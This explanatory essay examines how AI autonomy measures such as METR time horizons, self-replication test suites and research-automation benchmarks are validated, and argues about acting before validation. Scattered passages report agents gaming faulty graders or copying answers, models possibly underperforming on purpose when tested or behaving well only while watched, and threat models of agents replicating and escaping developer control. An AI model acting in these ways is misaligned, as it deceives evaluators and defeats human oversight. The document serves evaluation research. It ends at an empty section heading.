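# Acting on Unvalidated Measures of AI Autonomy Before Harm Occurs

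## What autonomy measures are and what it takes to validate one

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a computer's command line, so that it can carry out a series of actions towards a goal. An autonomy measure is a test or estimate of how well an agent pursues a goal without human help, including when something unexpected goes wrong. Developers of the most capable models and outside evaluators use these measures before release. They worry that an agent able to work alone for long stretches could also cause harm without human help, for example by copying itself to computers its developer does not control, or by speeding up AI development until people can no longer check the results.

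Some important decisions about safeguards and model releases depend on the scores. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) points out that many leading developers have committed to choosing safeguards based on measured capabilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in 2026, it stated that the model did not cross the threshold for automated AI research set in the company's safety policy.

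A developer deciding what to do with a finished model has a score that measures how well the model performed on a set of test tasks. The decision depends on what the model will do among real people, companies and networks, and nobody knows how well the score predicts danger there.

### The main kinds of measure

The best-known results come from timed task suites, which are collections of tasks that human professionals have also been timed doing. METR, a research non-profit, built the suite that Kwa and colleagues describe. Its original 170 tasks come mostly from software engineering and machine learning. In one very short task, the agent identifies which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person about three seconds. In one of the longest, the agent rewrites a tool for testing stock-trading strategies to run much faster, which takes a person about eight hours. METR later expanded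 the suite to 228 tasks.

An agent can do well on such tasks by following familiar routines, so other researchers test what happens when a routine stops working. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) took computing tasks that a capable model had already solved, identified an assumption behind the solution and broke it without telling the agent. For example, if a solution depended on saving a file in a certain folder, they might make that folder read-only. The goal and the grading stayed the same, and they kept only altered tasks that an agent could still solve. Their adaptation gap is the success rate on the original tasks minus the rate on the altered ones. On one set of 87 task pairs, the model Kimi-2.6 solved 74% of the originals and GPT-5.4-mini solved 76%. On the altered versions, Kimi-2.6's success rate fell by 12 percentage points and GPT-5.4-mini's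 by 29. Agents often encountered signs of the change but failed to work out its cause.

Self-replication needs a more indirect test, because letting a model attempt it on the open internet would be reckless. Testers instead break it into component skills. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, used the name "autonomous replication and adaptation" for the relevant abilities, which are acquiring resources, making copies of oneself and coping with new challenges in the wild. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes one set of tests, RepliBench, whose 20 evaluations include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing time from a cloud provider. These tasks are simplified, and a real attempt would also require stringing the steps together undetected. As an invented example, if replication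 took four independent steps and an agent succeeded at each 60% of the time, it would complete all four about 13% of the time, or more often if it could retry.

To measure AI research automation, the use of AI systems to develop better AI systems, evaluators set research problems. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), the model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, the same in every run, writes the code. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours on one high-end AI chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each of the eight tasks, and the best human attempt at each task is the standard. A model that needs 10 chip-hours to match what the expert achieved in 20 has a multiplier of 2. The benchmark tests only how well a model chooses and interprets experiments, not how well it chooses which problem to work on.

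A speed-up trial measures people working with AI instead of an agent working alone, so it gives only indirect evidence of how much work AI can take over. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 programmers to list real jobs from software projects they knew well, 246 in all. They then randomly assigned each job to allow or forbid AI tools. Jobs took 19% longer when AI was allowed. That result applies to the tools of early 2025 and not to current models, but random assignment is still the sound way to measure how AI affects working time.

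Surveys of staff cost much less to run. In early 2026 Anthropic asked 16 employees whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could, within three months and with modest improvements to the software around it, replace an entry-level researcher. The company relied on the answers because most of its autonomy tests were saturated, meaning that the best models came so close to completing them that the tests no longer showed an upper limit on the models' ability. METR objected in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as anything under 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%.

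### Calculating a time horizon

The time horizon has influenced public debate more than any other autonomy measure. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

METR starts the calculation by paying skilled professionals to attempt each task. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. If three engineers finish a task in 40, 60 and 90 minutes, the geometric mean is the cube root of 40 × 60 × 90, or 60 minutes. Long tasks are expensive to time this way. In its enlarged suite, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the rest.

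Next, the evaluators run the agent several times on every task and record each run as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, they set the pass mark at human performance.

They then fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. The horizontal axis is the logarithm of human time, so that going from 10 minutes to 20 counts as the same step as going from 10 hours to 20. Kwa and colleagues write the probability of success as σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) stands for 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). With natural logarithms this is the same as:

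P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task. Fitting finds the values of h and β that best match the agent's record. When t equals h, the fraction t / h is 1, and the probability of success is one half whatever the value of β. So h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

Take an invented agent that succeeds in 80% of runs on 15-minute tasks, 50% on one-hour tasks and 20% on four-hour tasks. A curve with h = 60 minutes and β = 1 passes through all three points: 1 / (1 + 15/60) is 0.8, and 1 / (1 + 240/60) is 0.2. The agent's 50% time horizon is one hour. Its 80% time horizon, read off the same curve, is 15 minutes. (Real data never fit so neatly, but Kwa and colleagues did find 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.)

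The steepness matters for safety, but the headline figure omits it. A second invented agent with the same one-hour horizon but β = 2 would complete an eight-hour task about 1.5% of the time, compared with about 11% for the first agent. If a single success at a long task could do harm, the two agents pose very different risks.

The name "time horizon" is also easy to misread. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon does not mean an agent can run unsupervised for two hours, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length. GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at roughly a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the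 rest. Task length is based on how long the work takes someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor. The tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the figure does not apply to other work.

### Construct, external and predictive validity

Psychologists who build intelligence and personality tests have long had to show that a score means what they think it means, and AI researchers have borrowed their vocabulary. Validity applies to a particular use of a score, and *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that anyone relying on a measure must show that it is valid for the specific claim they are making. For example, a time horizon might be a good basis for comparing two coding agents but a poor one for predicting which would try to escape its developer's control.

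Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure. A high score on an autonomy test might instead reflect something else, such as memory of a published solution. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two common faults: tasks that cover only a narrow part of the property, and scores that rise for irrelevant reasons, such as fluent writing. To establish construct validity, a researcher needs a clear definition of the property and tasks that cover its full range. The scores should also correlate with other measures of the same property and not with measures of unrelated ones. Agreement between tests is weaker evidence than it looks, because the tests may share a flaw. If every autonomy test uses tidy, automatically scored tasks, the results could agree closely and still not show how agents handle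 messy ones.

The construct validity of the time horizon depends on whether the time a task takes humans is a good guide to how hard it is for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this by estimating each task's difficulty from the successes and failures of 26 AI systems and comparing it with human time. Difficulty rose with human time over most of the range but hardly changed between about two and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

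External validity is the degree to which a finding holds outside the conditions of the test. Researchers assess it by repeating the measurement in settings closer to real use, with messier tasks and existing projects. Kwa and colleagues did this on a small scale by giving agents some real coding jobs from METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on these jobs as the people who maintained the code. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. An estimate of what an agent can do in a real company therefore depends heavily on whether the scale is based on the times of outside contractors or of people who already know the code.

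Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts the real-world outcome it is meant to predict. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) classes it as a form of criterion validity, the agreement between a score and some outside standard. To test it, someone must record the scores first and then gather outcome data, meaning records of what the systems did outside tests, from ordinary work to incidents and harm. Suppose an evaluator scores 20 models and counts how many break into computers without permission over the next year. If 8 of the 10 high scorers do so but only 1 of the 10 low scorers does, the score helps predict break-ins. If the counts are 4 and 5, the score is of little use for this purpose, even if it predicts success at programming well.

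Even this imaginary study would have to account for how widely each model is used, because a model with millions of users has more chances to cause an incident than one with a few thousand. Developers may also put stronger safeguards on high-scoring models, and if those safeguards work, the incidents that the score correctly predicted won't appear in the data.

### Unvalidated and invalid measures

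A new kitchen scale is unvalidated until someone tests it with a known weight. If it then reads 600 grams under a one-kilogram weight, it is invalid. In AI testing, people often confuse unvalidated with invalid and conclude that a score does not predict danger because no one has shown that it does. That conclusion needs its own evidence, such as high-scoring and low-scoring models that turned out to behave alike.

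Programmers' own estimates of how much AI sped up their work proved unreliable in the trial by Becker and colleagues. After finishing, they estimated that AI had cut their working time by 20%, when it had actually lengthened it by 19%. METR cited its experience with such trials when it doubted Anthropic's staff survey. That doubt is reasonable but doesn't refute the survey, in which different people answered a different question about a later model.

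Researchers can keep the distinction explicit when they grade evidence. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties that might lead to loss of control, meaning that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. They rated the overall case "weakly plausible", a label that describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the event. The rating was no higher because the tests were weak, especially in external validity, not because many results were negative. They rated situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible" because the most rigorous study had found evidence against it. Both ratings concern systems from before mid-2025, which are well behind today's.

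A developer cannot conclude from an unvalidated score that a model is dangerous if the score is high, or safe if it is low.

### Capability, tendency and harm

Autonomy measures mostly concern capability, which is what a system can do when someone sets it a task and wants it to succeed. Tendency, which many researchers call propensity, is what a system does when nobody has asked for the behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute's results on self-replication show that capability can rise steeply without evidence of the tendency. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the institute's tasks, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. In the same period, the institute saw no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

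Evidence about tendency can also change a risk judgement on its own. In its assessment of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm through misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

Whether harm follows also depends on the system's surroundings. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research identify three external factors: the deployment setting, the resources and opportunities to act available to the system, and its permissions. An agent would get the same score on a timed task suite whether a company let it only read files or also make payments, but its mistakes could do far more harm in the second case. Stix and colleagues grade harm by severity (how many people it affects and how badly) and persistence (how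 hard it is to stop).

If a model scores high on an autonomy measure but causes no incidents for a year, the score may have overstated its ability. The model may also have had the ability but no tendency to misuse it, or its permissions may have kept it from doing damage. To tell these explanations apart, evaluators need a record of what the model tried to do and what it had permission to do, as well as a count of incidents.

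## How well current measures track autonomy in the world

The time horizon has had closer public scrutiny than any other autonomy measure, and much of the criticism comes from the people who built it. In January 2026, METR published a note on the measure's limits by one of the original study's main authors. The author still believed the core results but thought readers overstated their precision and drew conclusions the evidence did not support.

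### What a time horizon leaves out

METR estimated a 50% time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is 11 times the bottom, whereas the interval for earlier models usually extended by a factor of about two in each direction. METR calculates the interval by repeatedly resampling its tasks and refitting the curve, so the width largely reflects which tasks happen to be in the suite. According to a note on the estimate, it was unknown whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are a little more reliable, because their results on the same tasks tend to be correlated, but a gap of 10% or 20% between two leading models still means very little.

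The figure also varies widely with the kind of work. When METR applied the same method to other fields, horizons in mathematics were close to those in software. Horizons for visual computer use, where an agent reads a screen and clicks on it, were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models had poor vision. At that ratio, a model with a five-hour horizon in software would manage screen tasks of only three to seven and a half minutes. The ratio comes from models released before 2026, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap. Judging whether an agent could copy itself across the internet therefore requires knowing which kind of work each step involves. A software horizon is little help in predicting whether an agent could pass an identity check that works only through a web page, unless the agent can find a way round it from the command line.

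Even within software, the tasks are tidier than most jobs. They are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a program can score the result. Real projects depend on earlier conversations, half-stated goals and other people. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on the messier tasks in their suite, and METR later found that performance dropped substantially when it judged a piece of work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between what a job paid and how often a model succeeded at it. Pay should roughly track the hours a job takes an engineer, so success should have fallen as pay rose. The January note describes the reason it didn't as unknown.

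Some work is worth handing to an AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, and a 50% horizon doesn't show whether a model is that reliable. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, which is more than its whole suite contains, and almost none of them could be faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, no model could score above 98%, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

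METR's curve also fits poorly on long tasks that an agent completes only occasionally, which matter most when a single success could do harm. The curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it cannot fit short and long tasks independently, and a model that improves at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

### Saturation

The saturation that led Anthropic to rely on a staff survey has also affected METR's task suite. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but the enlarged suite was nearly saturated by the time of METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026).

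In March 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, with an interval of about 5 to 60 hours. No task in the suite takes a person more than 30 hours, so over half of that interval is beyond the length of any task METR had tested.

The suite had few tasks hard enough for Opus 4.6 to fail, so small choices in the analysis changed its estimated time horizon a lot. When METR left out the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%. Almost all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5, including one that Opus 4.5 never completed and Opus 4.6 always did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's analyst thought the scores looked legitimate.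 If they are, the drop shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

Failing easy tasks can raise a model's calculated time horizon. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. When METR's analyst edited the data so that the model passed all of them, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the edit could only improve its record. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a more flexible curve predicted held-out results better than METR's standard one.

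The human times are uncertain too. METR's analyst estimated that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the researchers' estimates, which METR uses where it has no successful attempt, fall within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest listed times probably rank so high partly because those times are overestimates, which pushes up the best models' horizons. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, though the analyst could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, accounted for people who tried a task and failed, whom METR leaves out of its averages. This raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Nobody has established the net effect of the two corrections.

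When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it could establish only that the model's time horizon was at least 16 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are that long. The same day, METR added a notice to the chart saying that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. Lee (2026) had warned a month earlier, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that the chart might soon be obsolete.

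A saturated suite can still show that a model has an ability, but it loses its value as a rule-out test, in which a model's failure is evidence that it lacks a dangerous capability. A model that passes nearly every task would get much the same score whether its ability slightly or vastly exceeded what the hardest tasks require.

There were signs in early 2026 that some agents were well past the top of the range that current measures cover. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member described agents that had written a web browser or a C compiler, or moved a very large game to a new platform, projects that would take a person weeks or months. The agents' work was imperfect, but it was better than a simple reading of their time horizons would have predicted. The projects had exceptionally clear specifications, so they show what agents can do when someone has already decided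 what to build.

### The November 2026 update

METR responded with a more varied set of tasks, including tasks that should take people far longer than those in the old suite, as well as open-ended tasks that call for judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports new results, concentrating on public models and on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research.

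On the tasks with checkable answers, growth did not slow. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reported that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold a year. The January note had given a long-run doubling time of six to seven months, or three- to fourfold growth a year. The faster pace was not entirely new, though, because the same note found that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, doubling about every three and a half months.

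The new top of the scale is probably less certain than the old one. METR estimated how long the added long tasks take people, and its estimates for the earlier suite were noisier than its timed attempts. A figure of "about a week" could easily be off by a factor of two even if the fitting is correct.

Models did worse on tasks where success is hard to check. In one task, METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers then scored. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. That account is second-hand, from a report in MIT Technology Review, so "none" may overstate the result. In another task, the models graded philosophical arguments less well than human graders did.

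The split may exist because developers improve models through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. Code can be tested automatically, but it may take a year to learn whether a research direction was a good choice, and even then people may disagree. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in Newsroom America, welcomed the move towards more creative tests and was not surprised that models struggled with open-ended ones.

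How reassuring this is depends on the danger. Poor judgment about what to investigate is a real obstacle to automating AI research, which requires deciding which experiments are worth running. It is much less of an obstacle to breaking into a computer, because an attacker finds out at once whether the attempt worked. In this respect, hacking resembles the checkable tasks on which models are improving fastest.

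### Scores compared with real work

The best-known comparison with real work, the trial by Becker and colleagues, is now dated. It found that AI tools slowed programmers down at a time when benchmark scores were already climbing quickly. METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools but reported in February 2026 that the design was becoming unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to take part if they had to do some of their work without AI. Those who gained most from the tools were therefore likely to be missing from the sample, so the measured speed-up was probably too low.

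One way round that problem is to give everyone AI and vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants each had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for training a model. METR randomly assigned them Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. So the newer model helped people more on a real research engineering task. But the pilot covered only one task and measured running time, which a computer can check, so it supports the scores in the area where they were already strongest.

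Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, held the models to the standard they expect of human colleagues. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

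The November round tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the index that Epoch compiles from many benchmarks. The index alone would not have predicted this difference. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings, and they preferred their own output to better human work. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The tasks were also few and came from one organisation, whose staff set the standard and did the grading. Still, the weaknesses look very like those in METR's judgment tasks, which a different group designed for a different purpose.

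Figures from inside the companies show a much larger gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) compared METR-style time horizons with the length of task that OpenAI and Google reported their models completing in internal work. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the leading models of 1 September 2026, Naam's METR-style estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which would put OpenAI's at about 12 minutes.

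These ratios are uncertain because their horizons are extrapolated from Epoch's benchmark index, not measured by METR. The comparison may also exaggerate the gap. Company staff know their projects better than METR's outside contractors do, so the same job takes them less time and counts as shorter, and some of the requests they give a model may be impossible. Naam discusses this last objection and whether the index is the right basis. Even if the gap were exaggerated fivefold, the benchmark horizon would still be more than six times the one seen at work. An 80% horizon of several hours is therefore not a good reason to expect 80% reliability on several-hour jobs inside a company.

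Part of the reason is that benchmark tests don't cover everything maintainers look for in code review. The news summary *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, because their quality was poor or they broke the project's conventions.

### Whether rankings carry over to new tasks

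A benchmark that exaggerates what models can do might still rank them correctly. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Static Leaderboards* that benchmark designers should test whether it does. They define predictive validity as the correlation between an agent's rank on the tasks used to score it and its rank on tasks that are new to it. This is narrower than forecasting real events, but evaluators can measure it without waiting for those events to happen.

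Patel and colleagues' main evidence is a competition in which 149 teams built agents for maintaining industrial equipment. The organisers ranked entries on a public leaderboard and again on a hidden evaluation. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. In the planning part of the contest, the correlation across 20 teams was 0.69. In the execution part, it was −0.13 across 13 teams, so the public ranking did not detectably predict the hidden one. With so few teams, the interval for that second figure runs from −0.64 to 0.45, and Patel and colleagues call it suggestive only. The planning result is sturdier but only partly reassuring, because the order mostly held but hidden scores were on average 11.3 points lower than public ones.

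Modest changes to a task could lower scores by more than that. On a related benchmark, the pass rate was 84.1% for problems about bearings and 42.7% for problems about electric motors in the same format. When the questions used the vaguer wording of a machine operator, the success rate fell from 80.6% to 48.6%.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a more favourable result for rankings. It tested how well results on selected tasks from eight agent benchmarks could predict results on the rest. With the best ways of choosing tasks, the predicted order was right for at least 90% of pairs of agents. Predictions of absolute scores were less reliable. In one test on a web-browsing benchmark, the ranking correlation stayed above 0.90 even though the predicted scores were less accurate than guessing the average. The most likely reason these results differ from the competition's is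 that the tasks here came from the same benchmarks, whereas the competition's hidden evaluation tested agents on something less familiar.

Scores are more dependable for ranking models than for measuring each model's level of autonomy. A company choosing a coding assistant needs only the ranking, but a developer whose safety policy promises stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain score is relying on the level.

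### Errors in both directions

Some errors make a model look more capable than it is. Developers can turn any automatically scored task into training material, and they train heavily on such tasks, so a model may have practised thousands of questions like the one in a test even if it has never seen that question. To avoid overstating a model's ability, an evaluator has to make a scored task more realistic than the developers' own training tasks. This is hard to do, according to METR's January note.

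An agent may also score well without solving the task. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) audited 2,385 records of agents' work on 15 benchmarks, using a second model to detect misleading scores. To check the detector, the researchers labelled 53 records from a science benchmark by hand. The agent had copied the answer from a source in 38 of them and worked it out in only 12. The detector caught 29 of the 38, so a similar automatic audit would miss about a quarter of the copying. The 53 records served to test the detector, so they don't show how common copying is across agent benchmarks. Scores can also mislead because the benchmark itself is faulty. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* cites earlier work that found serious faults in seven of ten widely used agent benchmarks, such as tasks that a trivial program could pass or graders that accepted wrong answers.

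METR searches for this kind of cheating before it publishes a horizon. Software flags suspicious runs, and several people review them and correct the scores. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. Removing these cases gives a fairer estimate of capability, but they are worth recording separately, because exploiting a faulty grader shows something about an agent's tendencies that is not reflected in the corrected score.

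Other errors make a model look weaker than it is, and these pose a greater safety risk. The most common is weak elicitation, in which testers fail to draw out the model's full ability. An agent's performance depends on the software around the model, which determines what tools it has and how it plans and checks its work. In one study that Patel and colleagues describe, changing how the agent organised its work raised its pass rate from 43.2% to 55.5%. METR tries several such arrangements on a small practice set, fixes spurious failures and checks that the model had enough computing budget. It says this takes at least one to two weeks. After a model is released to the public, thousands of users can spend months looking for a better arrangement.

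A model might also fail on purpose if it recognises that it is being tested and its training has given it some reason to appear less able. Its score would then be too low, and this is the model an evaluator most needs to catch. In the GPT-5 evaluation, METR used the same review of the model's reasoning to look for deliberate underperformance and concluded that it was unlikely. OpenAI's answers to a checklist about how it had trained and tested the model added to METR's confidence. But reviewers can find a plan to fail only if it appears in the reasoning, and the checklist depends on the developer knowing the answers and giving them honestly.

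There is no reason to expect the two kinds of error to cancel out. Practice on similar tasks inflates scores mainly in coding and mathematics. Weak elicitation can lower scores on any task, but especially on unfamiliar work, where testers have little experience of what helps. Tests could easily overestimate a model's time horizon on software tasks while underestimating its ability to do something else, such as acquire money online.

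### The validated trend and the missing link to danger

The best-supported finding is that the length of checkable software task that AI agents can complete, called their time horizon, has grown exponentially for years. ErnestScribbler tried several ways of handling METR's figures for how long tasks take humans, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, even though a consistent error in those figures could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. If every task takes twice as long as METR thought, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. An error that grew with task length would change the growth rate. METR might have introduced such an error by hiring stronger engineers for its harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data.

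*WeirdML Time Horizons*, a second benchmark, found a similar rate of improvement, with time horizons doubling every 4.8 months (interval 3.8 to 5.8) on a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It is a rough check because language models predicted how long the problems would take people. It also put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 38 hours, more than three times METR's figure. Two methods can therefore agree closely on how fast agents are improving while giving very different estimates of a given agent's ability.

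No comparable evidence connects any of these scores with dangerous autonomy. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) listed two remaining tasks, finding better predictors of the capabilities behind loss of control and establishing how test scores relate to real-world ability. A year later the second is under way, in uplift pilots and tests on office work, but those studies compare scores with useful work that someone requested. Patel and colleagues, who make predictive validity their central demand, acknowledge having no data that link their rankings to outcomes after deployment, such as how often operators override an agent or how many incidents it prevents. Companies could routinely collect such records for the pump and chiller maintenance that Patel and colleagues study, whereas the equivalent records for loss of control would be of agents that had already escaped their developers'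 control.

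## The argument that waiting confirms danger only after catastrophe

The case for acting on autonomy scores without waiting for records of escaped agents has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Full validation of a danger measure requires the dangerous outcome to occur.
2. That outcome may be catastrophic and irreversible.
3. It may arrive too fast for anyone to respond after the first clear case.
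4. Some protective steps cost far less than the catastrophe.
5. So it can be right to act on a measure before anyone has validated it.

People usually wait because they expect to learn something that will improve their decision. A shopkeeper unsure about opening a second branch can wait for next quarter's sales figures. If the first three premises hold, the information needed to decide about an AI danger arrives with the harm, too late to prevent it. Premise 1 can be challenged because milder events might provide that information before a catastrophe does. Even if it holds, the conclusion is only that early action can be right. It doesn't settle which measure to act on or how much to spend.

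### Who made each step

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) defended the conclusion when AI companies had begun publishing tripwires without explaining how they chose them. A tripwire is a preset result that triggers a preset response. Karnofsky hoped that tripwires would eventually rest on public analysis of which threats are credible and what it would cost to reduce them. But thorough research could take years, and if companies waited for it, AI would advance and the risks could become harder or even impossible to prevent. Karnofsky therefore supported setting tripwires by "educated guesses" and refining them over time.

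Karnofsky also argued that since AI companies do not wait for an in-depth cost-benefit analysis before building more powerful systems, they should not wait for one before committing to precautions. This is a good answer to a company that demands proof only for the precautions, but it doesn't show that any particular guess is good.

Premise 1 appears in Karnofsky's earlier primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The ideal test of whether a model can help amateurs make a biological weapon would be to give some of them the model, ask them to produce and release the weapon, and compare them with a group without the model. Nobody could run that experiment, because it would mean releasing the weapon. An essay in Transformer, a publication about AI policy, made a similar point about evidence from the wider world, where ideally no such catastrophe will ever happen.

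Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) state premises 2 and 3 well in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested. They warn that powerful AI without safeguards could cause severe and sometimes irreversible harm, and acknowledge that experts disagree about how likely this is. They also quote an international expert report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the "evidence dilemma". Early action on thin evidence may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting may leave society unprepared, or even make the risk impossible to reduce if capabilities leap suddenly.

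Karnofsky built premise 4 into the choice of tripwires. Precautions should reduce the expected damage by more than they cost, and the cost includes any delay to useful applications. He used rough, informal estimates to look for threats with a nontrivial chance of doing over $100 billion of damage or a substantial chance of doing over $10 billion.

### Catastrophic and irreversible harm

Many AI harms do not fit premise 2. Karnofsky gives the example of criminals using AI to commit fraud on a large scale. The early cases would lead banks to spend more on detection, which would limit the damage. Karnofsky kept only threats that would remain very damaging after people had responded. Six capabilities met this standard, ranging from advising a non-expert on a biological weapon to automating AI research. The case was weaker for the two that involve cyberattacks. Karnofsky cites estimates that the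 NotPetya attack of 2017 did $10 billion of damage, whereas the Covid-19 pandemic cost trillions in lost output.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more basic objection in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. Catastrophic misalignment occurs when an AI system acts against the intent of its developer or user with disastrous results. They call this a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is above zero and that research might find out. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They also expect a dangerous system to fail in less important work first. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before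 anyone trusted it with something consequential.

A clean record in minor work may be weaker protection than it seems. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) cite the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful missions were part of the reason engineers neglected safety warnings before the disastrous tenth launch in 1986. An AI system might also behave well only while people are testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem in which developers have advantages, such as being able to examine a model's internal workings. Even so, developers would need working detection methods before a dangerous system arrived.

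The asteroid comparison also supports early action. Astronomers took a 2% chance of impact seriously without having seen one, and they could use telescopes to determine years ahead whether the asteroid would hit. AI researchers have no comparable instrument. Premise 2 therefore may hold for a narrow class of harms, but nobody knows how likely that is.

### Gradual harm and the chance to correct it

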